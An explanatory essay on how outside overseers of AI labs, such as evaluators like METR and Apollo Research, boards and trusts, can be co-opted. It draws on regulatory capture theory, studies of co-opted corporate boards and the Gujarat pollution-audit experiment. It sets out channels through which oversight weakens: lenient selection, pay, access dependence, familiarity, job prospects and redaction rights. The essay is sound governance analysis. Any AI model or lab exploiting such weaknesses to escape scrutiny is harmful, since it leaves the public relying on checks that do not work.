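# How external AI safety overseers get co-opted by the labs they oversee

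## What it means for an overseer to be co-opted

The companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, largely decide for themselves which models are safe to build, use internally and release. Outsiders check some of those decisions. Here, an overseer is a person or body outside a lab's management whose job is to check the lab's safety decisions. Many overseers depend on the lab they check. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that the labs largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public gets to read. Loosely, an overseer is co-opted when that kind of control leads it to serve the lab instead of checking it.

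Overseers have different powers. A board of directors can remove a chief executive or hold back a product, and a trust may have the power to choose directors. Evaluators and auditors can test models, read internal records, question staff and report what they find, but they cannot order a lab to fix problems. Advisory councils can only give advice, which the lab is free to ignore.

These powers depend on one another. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators working inside a lab take serious or unresolved concerns to its board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. An honest inspection can therefore achieve nothing if the board that receives it no longer wants to hear bad news.

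### From suspicion to proof

The worry is older than AI. In 1892 the corporate attorney Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that let a federal commission supervise the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, and that with age it would come to "take the business and railroad view of things".

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler turned this kind of suspicion into a general theory. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Established firms want the state to keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for their products and support their prices. A small industry with a lot at stake can outmanoeuvre a large public in which each person has little at stake. Economists now call this the theory of regulatory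 capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on Stigler's article that the phrase never appears in it. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket calls Stigler's most famous line an overclaim.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that later scholars took the claim over too easily. Olney's letter, which they quote, is a favourite exhibit, and they note that it records only what one interested observer predicted. It is no evidence that the commission went on to favour the railroads. Their own definition has a demanding clause in it: capture directs regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and does so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore supply three things:

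- an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- action by the industry, with intent, that plausibly caused a good part of the shift

Few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, comes closest, but even there they find industry action hard to prove.

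A slightly looser definition is more useful for AI overseers. An overseer is captured when its judgments or silences come to serve the body it oversees rather than the people it is there to protect. This definition drops the requirement of intent. Intent matters a lot for assigning blame but much less for knowing whether oversight works, because a lenient evaluator misses the same dangers whether or not the lab intended the leniency.

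Stigler described firms that wanted regulation because it shut out rivals. Carpenter and Moss call the opposite case corrosive capture, in which firms make rules or enforcement weaker than the law or the public interest requires. This is the likelier danger with a lab and its evaluators. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains something from compromised regulation, from strong capture, where the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new regime. Similarly, a somewhat deferential evaluator may still catch problems that nobody else would, but it can do net harm if its approval persuades people to trust a system they would otherwise have treated with caution.

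### Why agreement is weak evidence

An overseer who sides with the lab may be co-opted, or the lab may be right, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Suppose a lab declares all its models safe, but one in ten has a serious problem. A strict evaluator catches nine in ten of those problems, a lenient one catches three in ten, and neither raises false alarms. The strict evaluator will agree with the lab 91 percent of the time, and the lenient one 97 percent. A single clean report is therefore very weak evidence that an evaluator is lenient, and even ten in a row are less than twice as likely from the lenient evaluator as from the strict one.

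People who look for capture by asking who benefits make the same mistake. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that almost any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is nearly certain to find some. A lab benefits from a favourable report whether or not the report is true, so the benefit alone doesn't show that the overseer was captured.

### Six channels

A lab can first shape its oversight when overseers are appointed, because who is chosen largely determines what they will conclude. Researchers who study company boards measure co-option as the fraction of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. A lab may choose when it is evaluated as well as who evaluates it. Charnock and colleagues warn that when reviews happen at the lab's discretion, it may be more likely to commission one when it expects good news.

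Pay can also compromise an overseer. Under a client-pays arrangement, the inspected firm chooses and pays its inspector, so an inspector who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that could not get a top rating from one agency went to another, and investors relied on the ratings until the housing market fell. Owning shares in a lab creates a similar problem, even without a fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the lab they audit, but concedes that many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. Paying an overseer in advance reduces its financial dependence on the company but does not end it. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals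 against content decisions, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

An evaluator that takes no money from a lab may still depend on it for access to models, data and staff time. This access dependence can leave an honest evaluator without information it needs, which is a problem but is not capture. The threat of losing access can lead to capture, because it gives the evaluator a reason to avoid offending the lab. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research on both problems: developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Directors have a similar problem, since much of what a board knows about the company comes from the managers it supervises.

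Familiarity works more slowly, without bribes or threats. People who share offices, friends and a vocabulary with a lab's staff may start to find the lab's way of seeing things natural. Carpenter and Moss discuss this as cultural capture and hold it to the same standard of proof as any other kind of capture. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent. The disclosure shows that there is an opportunity for bias, but not that any finding was softened as a result. Closeness can also be useful to an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues report METR's comment that some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic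 would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

The hope of a later job can bias an overseer's judgment before there is any offer. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications regulator who cast pivotal votes in a series of decisions that favored the industry and, just over a year later, left for a vice-presidency at a company the agency regulated. They treat the story only as grounds for suspicion. The incentive need not favor leniency, since an evaluator who wants to be hired might try to impress the lab by finding difficult bugs. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which an overseer may not join the body it oversaw. American law imposes such periods in banking supervision and auditing, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists them among its protocols. In a field this small,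 cooling-off periods also make evaluators harder to recruit.

Finally, a lab can control what an overseer publishes and whether to dismiss it. A redaction right is the contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's public report. It can protect real secrets, but it can also leave readers with a conclusion they can't check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers about these redactions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar agreement with OpenAI, which lets the evaluator publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such rights stop a lab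 from hiding that something was omitted, but they don't help an evaluator that fears the lab will end the arrangement. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

### Picking a lenient overseer, or making one

These channels produce two kinds of bias. A selection effect occurs when the lab, or someone acting for it, picks a lenient overseer. A familiarity effect occurs when an overseer becomes more lenient after appointment, through time and personal ties. The two look alike from outside because both lead to a mild report.

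Take five candidate evaluators. Faced with a real problem, they would flag it with probability 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The differences need not reflect dishonesty: one candidate may use weaker tests, and another may want stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If a lottery assigns the evaluator, the chance of catching the problem is the average of the five:

(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.64

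If the lab chooses the most lenient candidate, the chance of detection falls by more than half, to 0.3, without anyone being corrupted. All five candidates would pass a test of formal independence, such as a rule against holding a job or shares at the lab, and the one chosen can report exactly what it believes. Nor does the lab need to be cynical. It may prefer evaluators who seem constructive and easy to work with, and those may happen to be the ones who flag less. But it does need some idea of who is lenient, because a lab that knew nothing about the candidates would do no better than the lottery.

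Rotating overseers on a fixed schedule does little about this if the lab picks each successor. If the lab must change evaluators every year, it can alternate between the two most lenient, and average detection rises only to 0.4. Requiring the lab to use all five evaluators before repeating any would bring the average back to 0.64, but only because it removes the lab's choice.

Familiarity is the problem that rotation can treat. Suppose the lottery picks the evaluator who starts with a detection rate of 0.8, and each year on site lowers that rate by 0.05. After four years it is 0.6. A replacement arrives without the friendships and habits, but also without four years' knowledge of the lab's systems, so rotation helps only if the lost independence was worth more than the lost expertise. This has to be measured, and the answer may differ between a bank and an AI lab.

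### How researchers measure capture

The most direct way to detect co-option is to compare what the overseer reported with a separate measurement of the truth. An experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did this with back-checks, which are independent second inspections of a sample of the auditors' work. A gap between the two readings shows that the reports are wrong and by how much. If the errors mostly favour the client, carelessness is a poor explanation. But the gap alone does not show how the auditor was co-opted, because a badly chosen auditor and one who has grown too friendly with the client can file the same false number.

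Random assignment is the way to find the cause. If a lottery decides which firms choose their own inspector and which get one from a central pool, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a difference in the accuracy of the reports comes from how the inspectors were selected. Where a lottery isn't permitted, researchers look for something close to one, such as a duty roster or a change in the law that reaches some firms earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their conduct. These designs can also separate the effects of selection and familiarity. Comparing chosen with assigned inspectors measures the effect of selection, while following assigned inspectors over several years shows whether their findings become more lenient as they get to know the firm.

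Most of the older evidence is correlational. Stigler tested his theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Limits were tighter where railroad hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains, and looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were good. These three factors account for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern is consistent with railroads and farmers getting the rules they wanted, but also with states with short hauls having other reasons to keep heavy trucks off their roads. Stigler granted that the causation between road quality and weight limits could run in either direction.

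In the chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter makes this objection to several generations of research. An agency's decisions may match an industry's wishes because the agency is captured. They may also match because the agency represents that industry among others, because it has sound reasons to give some firms more weight, or because the public wants the same thing. Studies of company boards have the same problem, since a chief executive who has stayed long enough to see most of the board replaced differs in many ways from one who arrived last year.

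AI oversight also lacks a reliable measure to check evaluators' judgments against. A second team can remeasure a smokestack's emissions, but nobody can measure whether a model would deceive its developers a year from now. Narrower questions do have checkable answers, and a lab or a regulator could create some by planting a flaw in a monitoring system and recording which evaluators find it.

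## Company directors appointed under the chief executive they monitor

A company's board of directors hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Shareholders elect the directors, but the company normally draws up the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always approve it. A chief executive who influences the list therefore helps choose the people who will judge their work. In 2005, the investor Carl Icahn called directors "cronies appointed by the very CEOs they're supposed to be watching".

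The usual safeguard is to appoint formally independent directors, who neither work for the company nor have other close ties to it, such as business dealings. Yet studies have found only mixed and weak evidence that companies with more independent boards get better results. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) suggests this is because the standard measure counts all independent directors the same, although many were appointed after the chief executive took office and owe their seats partly to the chief executive.

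### Counting co-opted directors

Coles and colleagues used records of directors at companies in the S&P 1500, a group of large, medium-sized and small American listed firms, from 1996 to 2010. That gave them nearly 19,000 company-years. Directors who joined after the current chief executive took office count as co-opted even if they are formally independent. Three of the measures matter most here:

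co-option = co-opted directors / board size

tenure-weighted co-option = years served by co-opted directors / years served by all directors

non-co-opted independence = independent directors who joined before the chief executive took office / board size

Weighting by tenure allows for the possibility that co-opted directors gain influence and grow closer to the chief executive the longer they serve. Non-co-opted independence counts the independent directors who were already on the board when it hired the chief executive. Coles and colleagues expected these directors to be the real monitors because they don't owe the chief executive their seats.

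A hypothetical ten-seat board consists of a chief executive who took office four years ago and nine independent directors. Six of those directors have joined since then, and three were already there.

formal independence = 9/10 = 0.9

co-option = 6/10 = 0.6

non-co-opted independence = 3/10 = 0.3

Suppose the six newer directors have served 14 years between them, the three older ones 24 years and the chief executive 4. Tenure-weighted co-option is then 14/42, or 0.33. The company can truthfully report that its board is 90 percent independent, although only three of the nine independent directors joined before the chief executive took office.

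The paper includes every director in board size and gives no special rule for the chief executive's own seat. The example counts the chief executive in the denominator but not as co-opted, because they joined the board on taking office and not afterwards. Counted this way, a ten-seat board can never score above 0.9, yet Coles and colleagues treat 1 as the maximum and estimate some effects at that value. If the chief executive counted as co-opted, the example would score 0.7, or 18/42 (0.43) with tenure weights.

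On the average board in the sample, 69 percent of directors were formally independent and 47 percent were co-opted. About half of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive. Co-option rose steadily the longer a chief executive stayed, but this rise was not visible in the formal measure, which hardly changed because new independent directors replaced old ones.

### Dismissal, pay and investment

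A board that monitors well should be more willing to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly. Coles and colleagues therefore measured how strongly dismissals depended on the company's stock return relative to the market over the previous year. Companies often describe a firing as a voluntary departure, so the researchers counted any departure before age 60 as forced. This is a rough rule, since some younger executives leave for better jobs.

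On a board with average co-option, the sensitivity of dismissal to performance was −1.33, negative because better returns mean fewer dismissals. On a board with co-option one standard deviation higher, about 79 percent, it was −0.48, almost two-thirds weaker. On a completely co-opted board it was −0.09, so performance made almost no difference to the chief executive's chances of keeping the job.

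This result concerns the link between performance and dismissal, and doesn't mean co-opted boards dismiss fewer chief executives overall. In the same regressions, co-option by itself was associated with more forced departures. One likely reason is that chief executives who leave have often been in office long enough to fill several board seats.

Chief executives' pay also rose with co-option. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option went with about 7 percent more pay, or $345,000 a year, on average pay of $4.9 million. Coles and colleagues found that the wealth of chief executives with more co-opted boards did not depend more on the stock price, so greater risk of that kind does not explain their higher pay. If anything, their wealth depended on the stock price slightly less, although the evidence for this was weak.

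The investment effect was smaller. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option was associated with capital spending about 3 percent above its average, and the relationship disappeared when Coles and colleagues compared companies within the same industry instead of following each company over time. They could not tell from their results whether the extra investment hurt shareholders, but they cite Pan and colleagues (2013), who found that investors reacted worse to a company's acquisitions as its chief executive gained control of the board.

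Formal independence explained much less of these outcomes. It had no detectable effect on the link between performance and dismissal, and where it had any detectable link to pay, more independent boards paid chief executives more. When Coles and colleagues separated the co-opted directors who were formally independent from those who weren't, a larger share of the independent ones was still associated with a weaker link between performance and dismissal and with higher pay. A larger share of independent directors appointed before the chief executive took office was associated with dismissals that tracked performance more closely, lower pay and less investment.

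The directors who had chosen the chief executive were stricter than those appointed later, so whatever made them stricter evidently outweighed any reluctance to admit a mistake by dismissing their own choice.

### Which way the causation runs

The longer chief executives serve, the more they are paid and the more board vacancies they fill, so co-option and pay could rise together even if no director did the chief executive a favour. To try to rule this out, Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between companies. They also stripped out the part of co-option that could be predicted from the chief executive's years in office. The remainder gave similar results, although the dismissal finding lost statistical significance in one demanding version. They found no sign that new directors' inexperience explained the pattern.

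Their best test used a 2002 rule change, when the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began to require that independent directors make up a majority of every listed company's board. Companies that fell short mostly complied by adding new independent directors. These directors all joined after the chief executive took office, so a reform meant to strengthen boards also increased co-option, for reasons that had little to do with the chief executive's performance.

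A simple comparison of companies before and after 2002 would mislead, because other reforms arrived at about the same time. Companies that already met the rule faced those reforms as well, so Coles and colleagues used them to estimate how the reforms had changed the relationship between co-option and, say, pay. They then subtracted this change:

effect of co-option = link at non-compliant companies after 2002 − change in the link at compliant companies

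The effect on pay remained clear. The effect on dismissals was in the same direction as before but significant only at the 10 percent level, and the estimated effect on investment was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The pay estimate is large enough to call for caution. Taken literally, it implies that going from no co-opted directors to a completely co-opted board would more than double the chief executive's pay. On the logarithmic scale used in the study, that is nearly four times the effect in the ordinary regressions. The calculation also assumes that the other reforms affected both groups of companies equally, and that the rule change removed all the usual bias at the companies it forced to act. The estimate supports the claim that co-option raises pay, but not any particular figure for how much.

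### Misconduct and unreadable reports

Weakly monitored companies should also break the law more often. *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?* (Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues, 2021) compared co-option with the penalties recorded in Violation Tracker, a database of fines of at least $5,000 for offences ranging from pollution to tax fraud. Across 696 American companies between 2001 and 2015, those with more co-opted boards had more violations and larger penalties the following year. The pattern also held for co-opted directors who were formally independent.

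Zaman and colleagues' estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in co-option goes with roughly 2 percent more violations. They also report a 4.3 percent rise in misconduct, which they convert into $323,000 of extra fines. But that 4.3 percent is a share of the average logarithm of penalties, so it is harder to interpret, and multiplying it by the average fine in dollars doesn't give a meaningful number.

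The paper's main comparison is also weaker than the one in *Co-opted Boards*, because it compares companies within an industry instead of following each company over time. A third factor may explain why a company has both a dominant chief executive and a habit of breaking rules. To address this, the paper examines 42 sudden deaths of chief executives, 17 of which led to a fall in co-option, and reports results consistent with its main finding. However, 17 cases is a small sample, and a death also brings in a new chief executive, which could itself affect the results.

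Zaman and colleagues also found that co-opted directors proposed fewer board agenda items, attended fewer meetings and received more pay than was normal in their industry. These findings point to disengagement as much as loyalty, because a director who doesn't attend meetings fails to monitor the chief executive but isn't necessarily protecting them.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the list of outcomes:

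- Tunyi, Hussain and colleagues, in *Co-opted Boards and the Obfuscation of Financial Reports*, studied 9,620 annual filings and found that co-opted boards went with reports that were harder to read. The effect was tiny: one standard deviation more co-option went with a change of 0.023 standard deviations in readability. Gull, Rind and Suleman (2025), in *Do Co‐Opted Boards Lead to Managerial Obfuscation?*, found the same direction in 7,912 company-years.
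- *Co-opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) links co-option to weaker environmental and diversity programmes, and links independent directors from before the chief executive's time to stronger engagement.
- Miah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Co-opted Boards and Anti-Takeover Provisions in US Firms*, found more defences against hostile takeovers at companies with co-opted boards, especially those that were performing badly.

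The takeover result matters because a hostile buyer can replace a poor chief executive when the board won't. If co-opted boards also put up takeover defences, they weaken this outside check as well as their own oversight. But the causation could run the other way, because a chief executive secure enough to obtain such defences may also last long enough to fill the board.

Most of these studies point in the same direction, but they aren't independent replications. Zaman and colleagues took their co-option figures from a dataset that a co-author of *Co-opted Boards* maintains at Temple University, and later studies apply much the same definition to overlapping sets of American companies. A flaw in the measure would therefore affect all of them. The studies also differ on when co-option does most harm. Zaman and colleagues found the link to misconduct strongest where the chief executive had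 little power, while the link to poor social responsibility was strongest where the chief executive had a lot.

### Who puts a name forward

The co-option measure is based on appointment dates. It relies on the assumption that a chief executive has some influence over every appointment made during their tenure, and does not show that they proposed or even favoured any particular director.

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) studied the chief executive's role more directly. They counted the chief executive as involved in choosing directors if he or she sat on the board's nominating committee, or if the company had no such committee. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent directors and more "gray" outsiders, who don't work for the company but have other ties to it. Share prices also responded less favourably to the appointment of an independent director when the chief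 executive had been involved.

The 2002 exchange rules required nominating committees made up entirely of independent directors. Chief executives were involved in selecting directors, as Shivdasani and Yermack define involvement, at about 54 percent of companies in 1998 and only 1.9 percent in 2010. Coles and colleagues found that co-option still predicted weaker monitoring after they accounted for formal involvement, so removing the chief executive from the committee had evidently not removed whatever co-option was measuring.

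A chief executive who doesn't sit on the nominating committee can still suggest candidates to it. Since 2003 the American securities regulator has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director, but *Searching for Directors* (Ferri, Ou and Wang, 2023) found that companies had disclosed the source for only about a quarter of 20,746 new independent directors. Of the directors whose source was disclosed, search firms had recommended 44 percent, sitting independent directors 30 percent, and the chief executive or another executive about 20 percent. A newer version of the paper gives nearly identical shares.

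By these numbers, most co-opted directors were not recommended by the chief executive. The true share who were may be higher, because companies have reason to withhold this information and Ferri and colleagues found some evidence that they do. Search firms are not always an independent source either. About a quarter of the directors they recommended already had a direct connection to someone on the board, and in 70 percent of those cases the connection was to the chief executive.

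At re-election, shareholders opposed directors recommended by the chief executive more often than those recommended by independent directors. Ferri and colleagues take this as a sign that the chief executives' picks sided with management. Yet the same people had not attracted unusual opposition on other boards where they had served before. This suggests that the chief executives had not simply picked habitual loyalists, and that a director who is generally tough may still be lenient with the chief executive who recommended them.

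Such deference comes from owing the job to a particular person, so it differs somewhat from a selection effect or a familiarity effect, and a search of the candidate's record would not reveal it. But shareholder votes measure boardroom behavior only indirectly, and investors may vote against a director simply because they read that the chief executive recommended that person. Despite the opposition, directors the chief executive had recommended were more likely than those found by search firms to still be on the board three years after appointment, and to be leading it or its committees.

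A director can have personal ties to the chief executive without having been recommended for the board. Hwang and Kim (2009) examined the boards of America's hundred largest companies for background that directors shared with chief executives, such as a university, military service or a home region. By the conventional standard, 87 percent of the boards were independent, but only 62 percent were when social ties were also counted. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, tied pay more closely to performance and were more likely to dismiss chief executives after poor results. Shared background is a crude sign of friendship, since two people can attend the same university and never meet. The differences are more striking because many of the pairs counted as tied must have had no real relationship.

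Other connections can help a board. Cai, Nguyen and Walkling found that more than 80 percent of new independent directors had a direct or second-degree professional link to the board they joined. LeBow College of Business' *Director Appointments* uses their research to argue that appointing directors through professional networks can add value to a company. People who have worked with a candidate know things that a CV doesn't show. But a network that helps a company find competent directors also helps it find agreeable ones. A rule against all ties would remove that bias, but the company would also lose what former colleagues know about candidates.

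### Long service and term limits

Directors might also become more lenient with time. The corporate governance specialist Nell Minow said that pressing a chief executive for answers "gets harder the longer they're on a board". Many investors and regulators agree and favour limits on how long a director can serve or count as independent.

Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, found that company value and accounting performance rose with the board's average tenure up to a point and then declined. They argue that directors learn on the job, but that the harm from entrenchment eventually outweighs the benefit of further learning. To get closer to causation, they studied sudden deaths of outside directors, which cause unplanned changes in average tenure. Share prices tended to rise when a death moved average tenure toward the best level and to fall when it moved tenure away.

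Research by Dou, Sahgal and Zhang (2015) seems to conflict with this conclusion. They asked whether independent directors should have term limits, and found that the longest-serving directors monitored better. Companies with more of these directors paid their chief executives less, dismissed them more readily after poor performance and were less likely to misreport earnings on purpose.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Dou and colleagues looked mainly at monitoring, but company value also depends on the advice directors give. A director who has served for twenty years may be excellent at refusing an inflated pay package but poor at judging a technology that did not exist when they joined. The studies also measured tenure differently. An average tenure of ten years can describe a board where everyone has served ten years or one that mixes newcomers with veterans,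 and these boards may behave very differently.

The long-serving directors studied by Dou and colleagues may have monitored well partly because they joined before the chief executive and so were not co-opted. In the sample Coles and colleagues used, the median chief executive had been in office for six years, so a director who had served for fifteen or twenty years had usually been appointed under an earlier one. Among co-opted directors, however, Zaman and colleagues found more misconduct where the directors' tenure was long relative to the chief executive's own.

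Experience may still matter in its own right. But companies may also let weak directors go after a few years and keep the good ones, which would make the veterans look better even if long service had improved none of them.

If the co-option explanation is even partly right, a term limit can backfire. In the earlier example of a board of ten, suppose the three older independent directors have each served eight years. If the company adopts an eight-year limit, those three leave and three new independent directors join under the same chief executive.

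| Measure | Before the limit | Just after the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Co-option | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Tenure-weighted co-option | 14/42 = 0.33 | 14/18 = 0.78 |
| Non-co-opted independence | 0.3 | 0 |

A limit on directors' total tenure can remove everyone who predates the chief executive without changing the board's formal independence. It replaces the directors who know the most and owe the chief executive the least with people who know less and owe the chief executive more. A limit on how many years a director may serve alongside the same chief executive would address familiarity more precisely, because veteran directors could stay when a new chief executive arrived. Either limit works better if someone other than the chief executive fills the vacancies. Long-serving auditors involve a similar trade-off between knowledge and closeness.

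### Seats that minority shareholders fill

Changing who appoints directors is a more direct remedy than changing how long they stay, and Italy has made the first change by law. Many Italian listed companies have a controlling shareholder, often a family or the state, whose votes could otherwise fill the whole board. A 2005 reform requires listed companies to give at least one seat to a candidate from a list that minority shareholders put forward, and those shareholders must have no links to the ones behind the winning list.

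The reform creates directors whose seats do not depend on the people in charge, and American data include few of these. Ferri and colleagues found that shareholders were the source of about 10 percent of new American directors with a disclosed origin. Most of those appointments came out of a settlement with an activist investor or a deal such as a merger, so the main comparisons exclude them. A company that has just settled with an activist is usually in trouble already, so its later results are weak evidence about the new director. The Italian law applies to both troubled and healthy companies.

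Company performance alone is a poor measure of minority-elected directors, because one director on a board of ten loses every contested vote. Coles and colleagues raise the same doubt about independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office, since they may have little influence if they are in the minority. A lone outsider can still obtain documents, ask awkward questions and put a dissent on the record. A fair test would therefore compare how often minority-elected directors and other independent directors on the same board object, and then track what happens to the decisions the minority-elected directors objected to.

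Even frequent dissent would not necessarily show good monitoring, because minority shareholders have interests of their own. A fund that wants a quick payout, for example, may elect a director who opposes sound long-term spending. The Italian rule also may not solve the problem studied in American research on co-option. The rule addresses the power of a controlling shareholder, while the research concerns chief executives at companies whose shares are mostly spread among many owners.

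### Limits of the board evidence

Weaker monitoring can be reasonable. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* describes an older theory, from Hermalin and Weisbach, in which a board learns over time that its chief executive is good and sensibly supervises less. The board would then become less independent during a successful chief executive's tenure even though no one had captured it. Coles and colleagues control for performance and years in office, but a board may know things about a chief executive's ability that are not in any database.

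Some companies may gain from co-option, because a chief executive who does not fear dismissal after a bad year has more reason to start a ten-year project. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports a positive link between co-opted independent directors and innovation, but the link for all co-opted directors was weak and depended on the measure used. Coles and colleagues found preliminary signs that co-option went with higher company value at firms that relied heavily on specialised knowledge and research, but withheld the detailed results until they had a firmer basis for them.

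Nearly all of these findings also concern outcomes that matter to shareholders and appear in public records, such as a chief executive's pay. Boards do much of their work in private, where they may talk a chief executive out of a bad idea that outsiders never hear about. Studies of pay and dismissals don't measure this kind of influence. Co-opted directors could have more of it than others, since chief executives may confide more in people they trust.

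Nobody has randomly assigned directors to companies, so researchers rely on rule changes and sudden deaths, which affect a limited set of companies and change several things at once. Their estimates are averages over many boards, and boards within each group differ widely. A co-option score of 0.9 doesn't show which directors on that board, if any, would ignore a problem.

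## Pollution auditors in Gujarat, and who picks and pays

Researchers have assigned pollution auditors by lottery, which they have never been able to do with company directors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A lottery decided which factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors and which had to accept auditors assigned by the researchers.

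### An audit for less than it costs

Gujarat's audit system began with a lawsuit that farmers brought in 1995 because the state had failed to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a research funder that supported the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring the more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year for about a day each time, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

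The scheme had many of the safeguards proposed for auditors elsewhere. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant subjects and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. It could also close plants that broke pollution rules. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10 percent of the plants in the study.

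Even so, regulators, auditors and factory owners all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

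### The four changes

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for this kind of audit. The lottery put 233 of them into a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system changed four things:

- **Random assignment:** the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
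- **Pooled payment:** the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges did not audit this class of plant themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
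- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year only, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To score accuracy, Duflo and colleagues calculated an error for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the errors for water and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks would score zero, and one who reported less pollution than the colleges found would score below zero.

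The back-checks put pressure on the auditors and also gave the researchers a measure of the plants' actual pollution. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges visited a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know these visits might happen, and the regulator never saw the results. Pollution varies from day to day, so only a consistent gap in one direction between the audit and back-check readings counts as evidence of bias.

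### Readings just below the limit

The bias was easiest to see for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the limit, while 59 percent of the back-checks were above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The back-checks did not cluster there:

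| Share of particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not show the same cluster just below the limit, as they would have if factories had cleaned up just enough to comply or regulators had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors reported. This is hard to explain if auditors were only hiding pollution, but it makes sense if many of them were writing down a safe number instead of measuring.

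Under the old system, about 56 percent of back-checks across all pollutants found pollution within the limits, and auditors' reports were 29 percentage points more likely than back-checks to show compliance. The new system narrowed this gap by 23 points, which cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The gap closed completely for air pollutants and shrank by about 60 percent for water pollutants. Auditors in the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system removed nearly 70 percent of this error.

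Some false reporting remained, as the table shows. Under either system, about three in ten plants also filed no audit in a typical year, a problem that more honest auditors can't fix. Duflo and colleagues saw signs that especially dirty plants in the old system were among the plants that didn't file.

### What the factories did

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollutants combined, but only the fall in water pollution was statistically clear. The estimated effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14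 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

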